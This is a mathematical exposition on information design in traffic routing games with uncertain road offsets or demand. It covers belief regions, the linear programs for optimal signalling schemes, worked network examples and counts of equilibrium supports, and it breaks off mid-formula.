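The cost curve rises in a straight line from 2 to 3, stays flat from m = 1/4 to m = 4/5, and falls in a straight line back to 2. The changes of support at 2/5 and 3/4 do not bend it, because the middle link is in use on both sides of each change and always costs 3. The middle link has slope 0, although the model strictly requires every slope a_e to be positive. If the middle link's cost were 3 + 0.1x, the cost with all three links in use would be (3.35 − 0.05m)/1.1, a little above 3, and the curve would bend at every change of support.

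Three links have seven non-empty subsets, and two of them never occur. For drivers to use only the middle link, both other offsets would have to be at least 3. That requires m ≥ 3/4 and m ≤ 2/5, which cannot both hold. If drivers used only the lower and upper links, each would have a travel time of 3.5 − m/2. This is more than 3 for every m below 1, so some would switch to the middle link.

### The function that the equilibrium minimises

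The general result starts from the convex problem that the equilibrium solves. For a fixed belief, consider the function

Φ(x) = Σ_e (a_e x_e²/2 + b̄_e x_e)

of the flows x_e. The derivative of Φ with respect to x_e is a_e x_e + b̄_e, the expected cost of road e. Moving a small amount of traffic δ from one route to another therefore changes Φ by about δ times the difference between the costs of the two routes. At the minimum no such move can lower Φ, so no used route costs more than an alternative, and the flow is a Wardrop equilibrium. Conversely, Φ is convex, so a flow that no small move can improve is a minimum. When every a_e is positive, Φ is strictly convex and has only one minimum.

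Functions with this property are called potentials. Koessler and colleagues place the traffic result within the wider theory of potential games, which Rosenthal (1973) and Monderer and Shapley (1996) developed for finitely many players.

The total travel cost is Σ_e (a_e x_e² + b̄_e x_e), which, unlike Φ, has no factor of one half in the congestion term. The equilibrium minimises Φ and the principal wants to minimise the total cost, so the equilibrium flow can differ from the one the principal wants. In the three-link network at m = 1/2, drivers put 0.5 on the lower link and 0.25 on each of the others, and each driver's travel cost is 3. A planner would put 0.25 on the lower link, 0.625 on the middle and 0.125 on the upper, for an average cost of about 2.84.

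### Each support has its own polytope of beliefs

Let π_v be the cost of the cheapest route from the origin s to junction v, so that π_s = 0. Suppose we know the set A of active roads, which reaches every junction from s. For every road e in A, from junction v to junction w, the equilibrium satisfies

a_e x_e + b̄_e = π_w − π_v.

Roads outside A carry no traffic. At each junction other than s and t, inflow equals outflow, and at t the inflow exceeds the outflow by the total demand d. The condition at s follows from the others. In a network with n junctions, there is one equation for each road in A and n − 1 for the junctions, as many as there are unknown flows and costs.

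These equations have exactly one solution. Each road equation gives x_e = (π_w − π_v − b̄_e)/a_e, and substituting this into the junction equations leaves n − 1 linear equations in the costs π_v. Their coefficients form a matrix called a weighted Laplacian, with the row and column of s removed and a weight of 1/a_e on each road. To see that it is invertible, take any numbers z_v, with z_s = 0, that the matrix sends to zero. Multiplying the result by z once more gives

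Σ_{e in A} (z_w − z_v)²/a_e = 0,

so z has the same value at both ends of every active road. Active roads connect every junction to s, where z is 0, so every z_v is 0. A matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero is invertible. The same equations describe currents and voltages in an electrical network with resistances a_e.

For parallel links there is only one unknown cost, π_t, and the matrix is the single number Σ 1/a_e. The equations then give

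π_t = (d + Σ b̄_e/a_e) / Σ 1/a_e,

with both sums over the active links.

The belief appears in these equations only through the average offsets b̄_e, which are linear in the probabilities μ_θ. The matrix depends on the slopes and on A but not on the belief. The flows and costs that solve the equations are therefore affine in the belief (a constant plus a linear part).

This solution is an equilibrium if every road in A has a flow of at least zero and every road outside A satisfies π_v + b̄_e ≥ π_w, so that no empty road is a lower-cost way to reach w. Since the flows and costs are affine in the belief, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in μ. The beliefs that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope called the belief region of A, which is empty for many supports. Griesbach and colleagues prove that flow and cost are affine on this region. The total cost is d·π_t because each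 driver's cost is π_t.

In the three-link network, the region for the support with the lower and middle links is the interval from 1/4 to 2/5. The middle flow, (4m − 1)/2, must be at least zero, which gives the left end, and the empty upper link must cost at least 3, which gives the right end. Each end also belongs to the neighbouring region, because a link can be both active and empty there.

Regions are convex, so if two beliefs have the same support, every belief between them has it too. With two states, a support that drivers abandon as m rises therefore never comes back. With three states, the beliefs form a triangle, which straight lines divide into polygons. If we add a third state to the example in which the lower and upper links both have an offset of 4, a new region appears around the corner where drivers are sure of this state. Everyone in that region takes the middle link, which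 did not happen at any belief with two states.

### Why the slopes must not be uncertain

The argument depends on the belief entering the equations additively. If the state changed the slopes, the belief would multiply the unknown flows, and the matrix would vary with the belief.

Griesbach and colleagues give an example with two parallel roads and one unit of traffic, of which x₁ is on the first road and x₂ on the second. In state 1 the roads cost 1 and x₂, and in state 2 they cost x₁ and 2. If drivers assign probability p to state 2, the first road's expected cost is 1 − p + p·x₁ and the second's is (1 − p)·x₂ + 2p. Setting these equal with x₁ + x₂ = 1 gives x₁ = 2p for p up to 1/2, and each driver's expected cost is 1 − p + 2p². Both roads are active from p = 0 to p = 1/2, yet the cost follows a curve over that range, falling from 1 to 7/8 and rising back to 1. Above 1/2, everyone takes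 the first road and the expected cost is 1.

Affine costs are also necessary. In another of their examples, the roads cost x² and x² + 1 in the first state, and these costs are swapped in the second. With probability m on the second state, the share of drivers on the first road is 1 − m and the cost is 1 − m + m², which is again curved on a single support.

### When the state is the number of drivers

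Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, let the state determine how many people travel, while the costs of the roads are known. In state θ, each member of a population of size one travels with probability d_θ. Members choose a route before they know whether they will travel, and those who stay at home pay nothing. If a share x_e plans to use road e, the road carries d_θ x_e in state θ. The expected cost of including the road in one's route is

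Σ_θ μ_θ d_θ (a_e d_θ x_e + b_e) = a_e·S·x_e + b_e·D,

where D is the average demand Σ μ_θ d_θ and S is the average squared demand Σ μ_θ d_θ².

Here the belief multiplies the unknown flow, as it does when slopes are uncertain, but the factor S is the same for every road, so we can absorb it by working with y_e = S·x_e. The cost of a road becomes a_e y_e + b_e D, and the flows y_e carry S units from s to t instead of one. The matrix is the same for every belief, and only D and S, which are both linear in μ, change. The rest of the proof is unchanged. On each belief region, the rescaled flows y_e and the cost are affine in μ, while the shares x_e = y_e/S generally are not.

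Suppose two roads have costs x and 5/6, and demand is 1 with probability m and 1/2 otherwise. Then the expected demand is D = (1 + m)/2 and the expected squared demand is S = (1 + 3m)/4. Everyone plans to take the first road as long as S ≤ 5D/6, which means m ≤ 1/2. The expected cost is (1 + 3m)/4 for m ≤ 1/2 and 5(1 + m)/12 for m ≥ 1/2, so it rises linearly from 1/4 at m = 0 to 5/8 at m = 1/2, then linearly at a lower slope to 5/6 at m = 1. For m ≥ 1/2, the share of the population that plans to use the first road is 5(1 + m)/(3 + 9m), which is not linear in m.

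Dividing the cost of every road by D shows where the support changes. It leaves a_e·(S/D)·x_e + b_e, the cost in a network where everyone knows that the demand is S/D. This ratio is the demand a traveller expects, because more people travel when demand is high, so travelling is itself evidence of high demand. If demands of 1 and 1/2 are equally likely, a traveller assigns probability 2/3 to the higher one and expects a demand of 5/6, which is the demand at which the first road's cost rises to equal the second's.

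The support therefore depends on the belief only through S/D. As this ratio rises, the equilibrium passes through the same supports as it would in a network with known and growing demand. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) studies that sequence, including in a network whose active roads change at demands of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. With affine costs, once the set of active roads changes, the old set never returns at a higher demand. The condition S/D ≥ r is equivalent to Σ_θ μ_θ d_θ (d_θ − r) ≥ 0, which is linear in the belief, so two such inequalities bound the region of beliefs for each support.

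With two possible demands, the expected cost never falls as the higher demand becomes more likely, because D and S/D both rise and the cost per driver does not fall when demand grows. With uncertain offsets, the expected cost can both rise and fall, as in the three-link network. Griesbach and colleagues found no direct way to turn one model into the other. Dividing by S instead of D leaves the slopes fixed and gives the offsets b_e·D/S, but D/S is not linear in the belief, so in general no fixed offset for each state reproduces these offsets.

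### Splitting the prior between regions

In a game with two states, the graph of the equilibrium cost C(m) against the belief m is a curve. A scheme with two signals produces one belief on each side of the prior, and its average cost is the height at the prior of the line joining the curve's points at those two beliefs. The principal looks for the two beliefs that make this height lowest. As a function of the prior, the lowest cost is the lower convex envelope of C, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds C.

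In the three-link network, the envelope is the horizontal line at 2, which joins the two ends of the curve. Full disclosure gives a cost of 2 for any prior, while revealing nothing can give a cost of up to 3. The envelope can also touch the curve between its ends, as in an example that Griesbach and colleagues compute for unknown demand. Their network has two outer routes, each with one road of cost x and one of cost 1/2, and a shortcut of cost 1/20 that links the two roads of cost x into a third route. Networks of this shape are named after Dietrich Braess, who noticed that adding a shortcut can slow every driver. The demand is 1 with probability m and 2/5 otherwise.

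| m | Routes in use | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/57 | shortcut route | 0.34 + 1.71m |
| 2/57 to 2/3 | all three | 0.38 + 0.57m |
| 2/3 to 1 | two outer routes | 0.28 + 0.72m |

The set of roads in use changes when the demand that travellers expect reaches 0.45 and again when it reaches 0.9. Between these values, drivers leave the shortcut as they expect more traffic, which relieves the roads with cost x and keeps the cost from rising quickly. Beyond m = 2/3 the shortcut is empty, so this relief ends and the cost curve becomes steeper.

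With a prior of 1/2, the cost is 0.665 under silence and 0.67 under full disclosure. The best scheme lowers it to 0.655 with two signals, which leave drivers with beliefs of 0 and 2/3 that demand is high. The principal always sends the second signal when demand is high, and sends either signal with equal probability when demand is low. Drivers therefore receive the second signal with probability 3/4, and their belief is then exactly 2/3, the point at which the shortcut empties. For a prior above 2/3, silence is best.

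Splitting the prior helps only if the resulting beliefs lie in different regions. Within one region the cost is affine in the belief, so the principal can replace two signals with one at their average belief without changing the cost. Each region is a polytope, so every belief in it is a weighted average of the region's corners, and the cost at that belief is the same weighted average of the costs at the corners. Some optimal scheme therefore uses only corners of regions. With two states, these corners are the beliefs where the support changes, together with 0 and 1.

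This guarantee no longer holds when the slopes are uncertain. In the example where the cost is 1 − p + 2p² up to p = 1/2 and 1 afterwards, the best scheme for a prior of 1/2 uses the beliefs 1 and 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29. The second belief lies inside a region and is irrational, so it cannot be the only solution of a linear program with rational data. When only the offsets or the demand are uncertain, a linear program can find the best beliefs once we know which regions they should lie in.

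## Finding the best signals when the supports are given

Suppose the principal has already decided which roads should be active after each signal and must now choose how often to send each signal in each state. The beliefs must average to the prior, and after every signal the drivers' equilibrium must have the intended support. A change of variables turns both requirements into linear conditions and the expected travel cost into a linear function.

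### The conditions for one signal

Take a signal σ whose support should be A_σ. Let μ_θσ be the probability that drivers assign to state θ after this signal, x_eσ the flow on road e, and π_vσ the cost of the cheapest route from the origin s to junction v. As in the previous section, the offsets are uncertain and the slopes are known. The equilibrium has support A_σ if every road e in A_σ, running from v to w, satisfies

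a_e x_eσ + Σ_θ b_e^θ μ_θσ = π_wσ − π_vσ,

every other road is empty and costs at least π_wσ − π_vσ, and the flows are non-negative and carry the demand d from s to t. These conditions stay linear even though the belief is now an unknown, because it multiplies only the known offsets. The total travel cost is again d·π_tσ.

Combining several signals creates a difficulty. Let q_σ be the probability that the principal sends σ. The expected cost is the sum of q_σ·d·π_tσ over the signals, and the beliefs average to the prior when the sum of q_σ μ_θσ over the signals equals μ₀(θ) for every state θ. Both sums contain products of unknowns, which a linear program does not allow.

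### Removing the products

We can remove the products by multiplying every condition for signal σ by q_σ. Each term that contained a belief, a flow or a route cost now contains that quantity times q_σ, and we give each such product a name of its own:

- q_θσ = q_σ μ_θσ, the joint probability that the state is θ and the principal sends σ;
- y_eσ = q_σ x_eσ, the flow on road e scaled by the probability of the signal;
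- τ_vσ = q_σ π_vσ, the route cost scaled in the same way.

The probabilities in a belief add up to one, so the sum of q_θσ over the states is q_σ, and we do not need q_σ as a separate variable. The problem becomes to minimise

d · Σ_σ τ_tσ

subject to the following conditions for every signal σ:

- a_e y_eσ + Σ_θ b_e^θ q_θσ = τ_wσ − τ_vσ for each road e in A_σ;
- Σ_θ b_e^θ q_θσ ≥ τ_wσ − τ_vσ for every other road, with y_eσ = 0;
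- the flows y_eσ balance at every junction except s and t, and bring d·Σ_θ q_θσ units to t;
- all y_eσ and q_θσ are at least zero, and τ_sσ = 0.

One more set of equations joins the signals. For every state θ, the sum of q_θσ over the signals must equal μ₀(θ).

This is a linear program. Given a solution, the principal sends σ in state θ with probability q_θσ/μ₀(θ). Dividing the other variables by q_σ gives the flows and route costs after each signal. If q_σ is zero, σ is never sent and there is nothing to recover. The conditions for σ then describe a network with no traffic and no offsets, and we saw that such equations have only the zero solution, so an unused signal adds nothing to the cost.

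Given a support for each signal, an algorithm can find the best scheme with those supports in time polynomial in the number of states, roads and signals (Griesbach et al. 2022, Theorem 3). The standard model of Sioux Falls, a test network in traffic research, has 24 junctions and 76 roads, so with two states and two signals the program has only 2 × (2 + 76 + 24) = 204 variables.

The solution is the best scheme only for the chosen supports. In the three-link network of the previous section, with both states equally likely, the supports "lower link alone" and "upper link alone" lead to full disclosure at a cost of 2. The supports "lower and middle" and "middle and upper" lead to a cost of 3, which is no better than revealing nothing. For "lower alone" with "lower and middle", the program has no solution, since these supports require m to be at most 2/5 and the beliefs must average to 1/2.

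### Two links by hand

A smaller example is easy to solve completely. One unit of traffic chooses between link 1, which costs x, and link 2, which costs x + b. The offset b is 2 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, and the states are equally likely. If the principal sends no signal, drivers expect an offset of 1.25, so everyone uses link 1 at a cost of 1, which is less than the expected cost of switching to link 2.

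Suppose one signal has the support {link 1} and another has the support {both links}. Let g₁ and g₂ be the joint probabilities of the first signal with states 1 and 2, and let h₁ and h₂ be those of the second.

After the {link 1} signal, all traffic takes link 1. The scaled flow is g₁ + g₂, and so is the scaled cost, since link 1 has slope 1 and no offset. Link 2's scaled cost must be at least as high, so 2g₁ + g₂/2 ≥ g₁ + g₂, which simplifies to g₂ ≤ 2g₁.

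After the {both links} signal, the scaled flows y₁ and y₂ satisfy

y₁ = τ,  y₂ + 2h₁ + h₂/2 = τ,  y₁ + y₂ = h₁ + h₂.

Adding the first two equations and using the third gives τ = 3h₁/2 + 3h₂/4. The flow on link 2 is y₂ = h₂/4 − h₁/2, which is nonnegative if h₂ ≥ 2h₁.

The prior requires g₁ + h₁ = 1/2 and g₂ + h₂ = 1/2. Substituting these into the total cost leaves

g₁ + g₂ + 3h₁/2 + 3h₂/4 = 1 + h₁/2 − h₂/4.

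The cost is lowest when h₁ is as small as possible and h₂ is as large as possible, so h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1/2. This choice satisfies every condition and gives a cost of 7/8 = 0.875. The principal sends the {link 1} signal in state 1 and the {both links} signal in state 2, which is full disclosure. In state 1 every driver has a cost of 1. In state 2 three quarters of the drivers take link 1, the rest take link 2, and every driver has a cost of 0.75.

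Two links have three non-empty supports and therefore three pairs of different supports:

| Supports | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| {link 1} and {both links} | 0.875 |
| {link 1} and {link 2} | 1 |
| {link 2} and {both links} | no scheme exists |

Drivers never use link 2 alone, because link 1 would then be empty and have no delay. The program therefore gives any signal with support {link 2} a probability of zero. In the second row, the principal can send only the {link 1} signal, which is the same as sending no signal. The third row is infeasible because the principal would have to send the {both links} signal every time, which would leave the probability of state 2 at its prior of 1/2, and that signal requires at least 2/3.

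### The same program for uncertain demand

When the state is the number of drivers, the linear program changes in two places. The offset term for road e becomes b_e times the sum of d_θ q_θσ over the states, and the flows carry the sum of d_θ² q_θσ from s to t. These sums are the average demand D and average squared demand S of the previous section, each multiplied by q_σ. Griesbach and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem, again with a running time polynomial in the number of states, roads and signals.

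The best scheme in the two-link example was full disclosure, but the program can also produce schemes that mix states. We can see this in the network with a shortcut from the previous section, where demand is 1 or 2/5 with equal probability. Let q_H and q_L be the joint probabilities of a signal with high and low demand. Multiplying the costs we found there by the probability of the signal gives:

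| Routes in use | Scaled cost | Condition on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| shortcut route | 0.34 q_L + 2.05 q_H | q_H ≤ (2/55) q_L |
| all three | 0.38 q_L + 0.95 q_H | (2/55) q_L ≤ q_H ≤ 2 q_L |
| two outer routes | 0.28 q_L + 1.00 q_H | q_H ≥ 2 q_L |

Suppose the principal wants one signal to fill only the shortcut route and another to fill only the two outer routes. High demand costs 1.00 under the outer-route signal and 2.05 under the shortcut signal, so the principal always sends the outer-route signal when demand is high. Low demand is also cheaper under the outer-route signal, at 0.28 against 0.34, but the condition q_H ≥ 2 q_L limits its share. With q_H = 1/2, at most 1/4 of the probability can come from low demand. The remaining 1/4 goes to the shortcut signal, and the total cost is

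0.34 × 1/4 + 0.28 × 1/4 + 1.00 × 1/2 = 0.655.

This is the optimal scheme of the previous section, with beliefs of 0 and 2/3 that demand is high. The support changes at 2/3, so pairing the shortcut route with "all three" gives the same scheme and the same cost of 0.655. If we pair "all three" with "two outer routes" instead, the lowest cost is 0.665, the same as sending no signal, so a wrong guess about the supports can rule out every useful signal.

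### Merging signals

If two signals lead to the same support, the principal can merge them without changing the cost. In the linear program, the merged signal's joint probabilities, scaled flows and scaled route costs are the sums of the original signals' values. These sums satisfy the conditions for that support because the conditions have no constant terms. So some optimal scheme gives every signal a different support and, by the weighted-average argument in the first section, uses no more signals than there are states.

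In Proposition 2 of their 2022 preprint, Griesbach and colleagues make the stronger claim that some optimal scheme never uses two signals where one support contains the other. Their proof again adds up the variables of the two signals, but this step fails for nested supports. After the signal with the smaller support, a road that belongs only to the larger support may cost strictly more than the cheapest way to reach its end. The sums then satisfy only an inequality for that road, while the larger support requires an equation.

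The two-link example disproves the claim. Adding up the variables puts 7/8 of the traffic on link 1 and 1/8 on link 2, with an average offset of 1.25. Link 1 would then cost 0.875 and link 2 would cost 1.375, so the drivers on link 2 would switch. In the equilibrium after the merged signal, everyone takes link 1 at a cost of 1.

The claim fails here for every optimal scheme. If m is the probability of state 2, the equilibrium cost is 1 up to m = 2/3 and 1.5 − 0.75m for larger m. Full disclosure gives an average cost of 1 − 0.25m, which is strictly lower for every m strictly between 0 and 1. An optimal scheme must therefore reveal the state to drivers, so its supports are {link 1} in state 1 and {both links} in state 2.

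The 2022 paper takes up a single page in the conference proceedings, according to *Information Design for Bayesian Networks*, a project page from the Berlin mathematics research centre MATH+. The preprint is therefore the full text, and there is no longer version that could settle the matter. Griesbach and colleagues repeat the claim in the companion paper on uncertain demand, which appeared in full in 2024. Their own first example, the two roads with costs of x and 5/6 from the previous section, contradicts it. When demands of 1/2 and 1 are equally likely, full disclosure costs 13/24, about 0.542, while disclosing nothing costs 0.625. Only the first road is active when demand is low, and both are active when it is high. The cost as a function of the belief again lies strictly above the full-disclosure line, so every optimal scheme has these nested supports.

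Merging signals with nested supports can also lower the cost, so no simple rule replaces the claim. MATH+ describes a network with a shortcut. In state 1, all roads are active and the cost is 2. In state 2, all roads except the shortcut are active and the cost is 3/2. With equal priors, full disclosure costs 7/4. Sending a single signal in both states costs only 3/2, because the equilibrium at the merged belief is better than the sum of the old variables implies.

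The error matters when searching through supports. Of all pairs of subsets of 10 roads, 58,025 (about 11 per cent) are nested. Skipping them would save little time, and in the two-link example it would leave only the pair {link 1} and {link 2} and raise the cost from 0.875 to 1. Theorem 3 is unaffected, because it applies to any given supports, nested or not.

### Counting the candidates

A network with |E| roads has 2^|E| sets of roads. Since M signals with different supports are enough for M states, the number of support collections to try is at most

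C(2^|E|, M),

which is the count that Griesbach and colleagues gave in 2022. Schemes with fewer signals need no separate count, because the linear program can give a signal a probability of zero. The number is an upper bound, since many sets of roads cannot be supports. A support must, for example, contain a route from the origin to every junction.

When there are several populations of drivers, each has its own origin, destination and least-cost routes, and therefore its own set of active roads. Each population has 2^|E| possible supports, so K populations have 2^(K|E|) possible support profiles, and the bound becomes C(2^(K|E|), M). For example, two populations on 10 roads have as many possible support profiles as one population on 20 roads.

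The table gives the bound for some small cases and the time a computer solving a thousand linear programs per second would need to try them all.

| Roads | Populations | States | Support collections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 523,776 | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 178,433,024 | 2 days |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 17 years |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 17 years |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 6 million years |
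| 76 | 1 | 2 | about 2.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁵ years |

The last row has as many roads as the Sioux Falls network.

These numbers overstate the work needed, even for a method that uses no knowledge of the network. Theorem 3 allows any number of signals, so a single linear program can include one signal for every possible support. Including impossible supports is harmless because their signals get a probability of zero, as {link 2} did in the two-link example. For 10 roads, 6 junctions and two states, this program has 1,024 signals with 18 variables each, or 18,432 variables, and it replaces more than half a million small programs. A third state would multiply the number of support collections by 341 but add only one variable per signal.

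The single program still grows exponentially with the number of roads, and for Sioux Falls it would need about 7.6 × 10²² signals. It becomes practical if we know a short list that contains every support an optimal scheme might use. The list may contain extra supports, since the program does not have to use them. MATH+ therefore describes the signalling problem as computing all the supports that appear for some belief. The length of that list depends on the network.

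### What the count does and does not imply

A support collection can serve as a short proof that some scheme brings the expected cost down to a given target. Writing it down takes one bit per road for each signal, or 152 bits for Sioux Falls with two states. To check the proof, a computer solves the linear program and compares its value with the target. The question "is there a scheme with at most this cost?" is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. If one collection misses the target, another may still meet it, so the same method gives no short proof of "no".

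Membership in NP only limits how hard a problem can be, since easy problems belong to NP too. A large number of candidates does not show that a problem is hard either. With 20 parallel links, one population and two states, there are about 5.5 × 10¹¹ support pairs, but Griesbach and colleagues proved in 2022 that full disclosure is always optimal on such a network, so finding the best scheme requires no search.

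A principal can sometimes avoid searching through supports even when full disclosure is not optimal. For uncertain demand with two possible values, Griesbach and colleagues give an FPTAS, which finds a scheme whose cost is within a factor 1 + ε of the lowest. It relies on the equilibrium cost C(m) never falling as the probability m of high demand rises.

The algorithm computes C at a set of sample beliefs on both sides of the prior. On each side, the distance from the prior shrinks by a factor of 1 + δ from one sample to the next, where δ = ε/3. The algorithm then tries every pair with one sample on each side, as well as sending no signal, and keeps the option with the lowest expected C. Computing each value of C takes one convex problem, so the algorithm does not need to guess a support.

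Suppose the best scheme uses the beliefs a below the prior and b above it. Some sample lies at or just below a, at most 1 + δ times as far from the prior as a is. Another lies at or just below b, closer to the prior by a factor of at most 1 + δ. Since C never decreases, neither sample costs more than the belief it replaces. The total cost rises only because the principal must send the more expensive signal a little more often, and it rises by a factor of at most (1 + δ)², which is less than 1 + ε for ε below 1.

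The samples must reach close enough to the prior to cover every possible a and b. The best beliefs can be taken from the points where the support changes, and these points solve linear programs built from the input data. They are therefore fractions whose denominators have only polynomially many digits, so they cannot lie extremely close to the prior unless they equal it. Because the samples are spaced geometrically, polynomially many are enough, even if the support changes exponentially many times between 0 and 1.

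In the shortcut network with a prior of 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the sampled beliefs include 0 and about 0.664, which is just below the optimal 2/3. This pair gives a cost of about 0.6551, compared with the optimum of 0.655. The error is about 0.02 per cent, far below the 10 per cent guarantee.

The proof does not carry over to uncertain offsets, where the cost can both rise and fall between two states, as it does in the three-link network. A sample just below the best belief could then have a higher cost than the belief itself. For uncertain offsets in general networks, Bhaskar and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the lowest cost within any factor smaller than 4/3. Their argument does not depend on the number of supports.

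## How many supports occur as beliefs vary

A list of the supports that occur at some belief is enough to find the best signals with one linear program. This list is usually far shorter than a list of all sets of roads, but on some networks it still grows exponentially.

### Searching the line of beliefs

In their 2022 preprint, Griesbach and colleagues describe a way to list the supports when there are two states. We pick any probability m of state 2, compute the equilibrium by solving its convex problem, and note which roads are active. The conditions for this support are linear, so two linear programs find the smallest and largest m at which it occurs. This leaves at most one unexplored interval on each side, and we repeat the procedure in these intervals until none remain.

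In the three-link network, we might start at m = 1/2, where drivers use all three links. Two linear programs show that this support extends from 2/5 to 3/4. On the left, we try the midpoint of the remaining interval, m = 1/5, where drivers use only the lower link. This support extends from 0 to 1/4, and between 1/4 and 2/5 drivers use the lower and middle links. On the right, we try m = 7/8, where drivers use only the upper link. This support extends from 4/5 to 1, and between 3/4 and 4/5 drivers use the middle and upper links. The search ends after five equilibrium computations and ten linear programs.

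Once drivers abandon a support as m rises, they never return to it, so each equilibrium computation finds a support that was not yet on the list. If K supports occur, the search solves at most K convex problems and 2K linear programs. Its running time is polynomial in the network size and K.

With three states, the beliefs form a triangle, and removing one support's polygon from it can leave a region with holes and corners instead of two intervals. The simple recursion then no longer works.

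Uncertain demand is an exception because the support depends only on S/D, the demand that drivers expect. S/D always lies between the smallest and largest possible demand, and it can take every value in between even if drivers consider only those two extremes possible. Intermediate demands therefore add no supports, however many states there are. The supports that occur as beliefs vary are the same as those that occur as a known demand grows from its smallest to its largest value.

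*Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (Klimm and Warode, 2018) gives an algorithm that follows the equilibrium as demand grows, extending a method Katzenelson devised for electrical networks. Within one support, the cost of reaching each junction changes linearly with demand, so the algorithm computes the direction of change and moves along it until some road starts or stops carrying traffic. A small correction to the matrix used in that computation then gives the new direction. For n junctions and K changes of support, the running time is of order n^2.4 + n²K, provided that no two roads change at the same demand. If several do, the algorithm solves a convex problem to find the next support.

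For some networks K must be small. A series-parallel network is built from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019) prove in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* that, on such a network, a road on one of the fastest routes between origin and destination remains on one as demand grows. The number of changes is therefore at most the number of roads or the number of routes, whichever is smaller.

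### A Braess network inside a Braess network

A network with a shortcut is not series-parallel, and the flow on one of its roads can rise and then fall to zero as demand grows. Take a Braess network with origin s₁, destination t₁ and two junctions, s₀ and t₀. At flow x, the travel time is 2x on the roads s₁→s₀ and t₀→t₁, x on the shortcut s₀→t₀, and x + 3 on each of the two bypasses, s₁→t₀ and s₀→t₁. Up to a demand of 1, everyone takes the shortcut. Between 1 and 6, drivers also use the bypasses, and the flow on the shortcut falls from 1 to 0. Above 6, drivers use only the bypass routes. This gives three supports.

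Now we use this whole network as the shortcut of a larger one. Add an origin s₂ and a destination t₂, with roads s₂→s₁ and t₁→t₂ that cost 2x and two new bypasses, s₂→t₁ and s₁→t₂, that cost x + 31. The flow through the inner network again rises and then falls, so the inner network goes through its three supports once forwards and once backwards:

| Total demand | Flow through the inner network | Inner network uses | New bypasses |
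|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | shortcut | empty |
| 1 to 6 | rises from 1 to 6 | shortcut and bypasses | empty |
| 6 to 8 | rises from 6 to 8 | bypasses | empty |
| 8 to 20 | falls from 8 to 6 | bypasses | in use |
| 20 to 49 | falls from 6 to 1 | shortcut and bypasses | in use |
| 49 to 62 | falls from 1 to 0 | shortcut | in use |
| above 62 | 0 | nothing | in use |

If the inner network has K supports, the larger one has 2K + 1, because K occur while the inner flow rises, K while it falls, and one more when the inner network is empty. Starting from a single road with one support, we get 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^(j+1) − 1 supports after j levels. Each level adds only two junctions and four roads. The constants in the costs must grow by a factor of a little over eight per level, which adds about one digit to each, so the description of the network stays short.

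So far the demand has varied, but the principal controls only beliefs. Griesbach and colleagues link the two by adding a direct road from the origin to the destination, with a travel time that depends on the state. The total demand is fixed, and drivers who believe the direct road is slow take the nested network, so a change in belief changes the demand on that network.

In the two-level example, let 70 units of traffic travel from s₂ to t₂, and let the direct road cost x/10 in state 1 and x/10 + 200 in state 2. At m = 0, all but 0.77 units take the direct road. As m rises, traffic moves to the nested network, which passes through all seven supports. The support changes at m = 0.0105, 0.148, 0.204, 0.295, 0.5145 and 0.616. At m = 0.68 the last drivers leave the direct road, which gives an eighth support.

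With j levels, the construction produces 2^(j+1) supports from 2j + 2 junctions and 4j + 2 roads. Ten levels give 2,048 supports on 22 junctions and 42 roads, although there are only 22 routes from origin to destination. This is a tiny fraction of the 4.4 trillion subsets of 42 roads. But with 60 levels the network has 242 roads, fewer than a model of one Berlin district, and about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ supports, all of which the recursive search would have to visit.

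Griesbach and colleagues adapt the construction to uncertain demand, where two possible demands are enough to produce exponentially many supports. Klimm and Warode had already shown that a list of the equilibria for every demand can be exponentially long.

### Parallel links

On parallel links, a driver only chooses which link to take, and the list of supports is always short. A link is active exactly when its expected offset is no higher than the equilibrium cost, so the support consists of the first few links in order of expected offset.

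With two states, each link's expected offset is a straight line in m. Two lines cross at most once, so n links have at most n(n − 1)/2 crossings, and their order by expected offset can take at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 forms as m varies. Each order has n possible supports, consisting of the first k links for k from 1 to n. This gives the O(n³) bound in the 2022 preprint. For 20 links, the bound is 20 × 191 = 3,820 supports, compared with 1,048,575 non-empty sets of links.

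A more careful count gives a smaller bound. When two neighbours in the order change places, only the starting section that ends between them changes. Each crossing therefore adds at most one new set to the original n, and the total is at most n(n + 1)/2, or 210 for 20 links. For three links the bound is 6. In the three-link network, the sixth set contains the lower and upper links but not the middle one. It is a starting section for m between 2/5 and 3/4 but, as we saw, it is never a support.

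When a single population of drivers uses parallel links, the principal does not need this list, because full disclosure is always optimal. That theorem does not cover several populations that are each allowed on only some of the links, as when a city bars lorries from certain roads.

Suppose there are r populations. A link cannot cost less than the equilibrium cost of any population allowed on it, because a population with a higher cost would switch to it. All its traffic therefore comes from the populations with the highest cost among those allowed on it. To find the support of one population, we take the links whose expected offset is at most that population's cost, which again form a starting section of the order, and remove those open to a population with a higher cost.

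For a given order there are at most n starting sections. The links open to a population fall into 2^(r−1) classes according to which other populations may use them, and the population is active in one or more of these classes. Each population therefore has at most n × (2^(2^(r−1)) − 1) supports, and the number of support profiles is at most the r-th power of this. The preprint gives the second factor as 2^(r−1) − 1, which is presumably a misprint because it would be zero when there is only one population (r = 1).

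More states increase the number of orders. With M states, beliefs have M − 1 free coordinates, and the beliefs at which two given links have equal expected offsets form a hyperplane. There are at most H = n(n − 1)/2 hyperplanes, and these cut the space of beliefs into at most

C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, M − 1)

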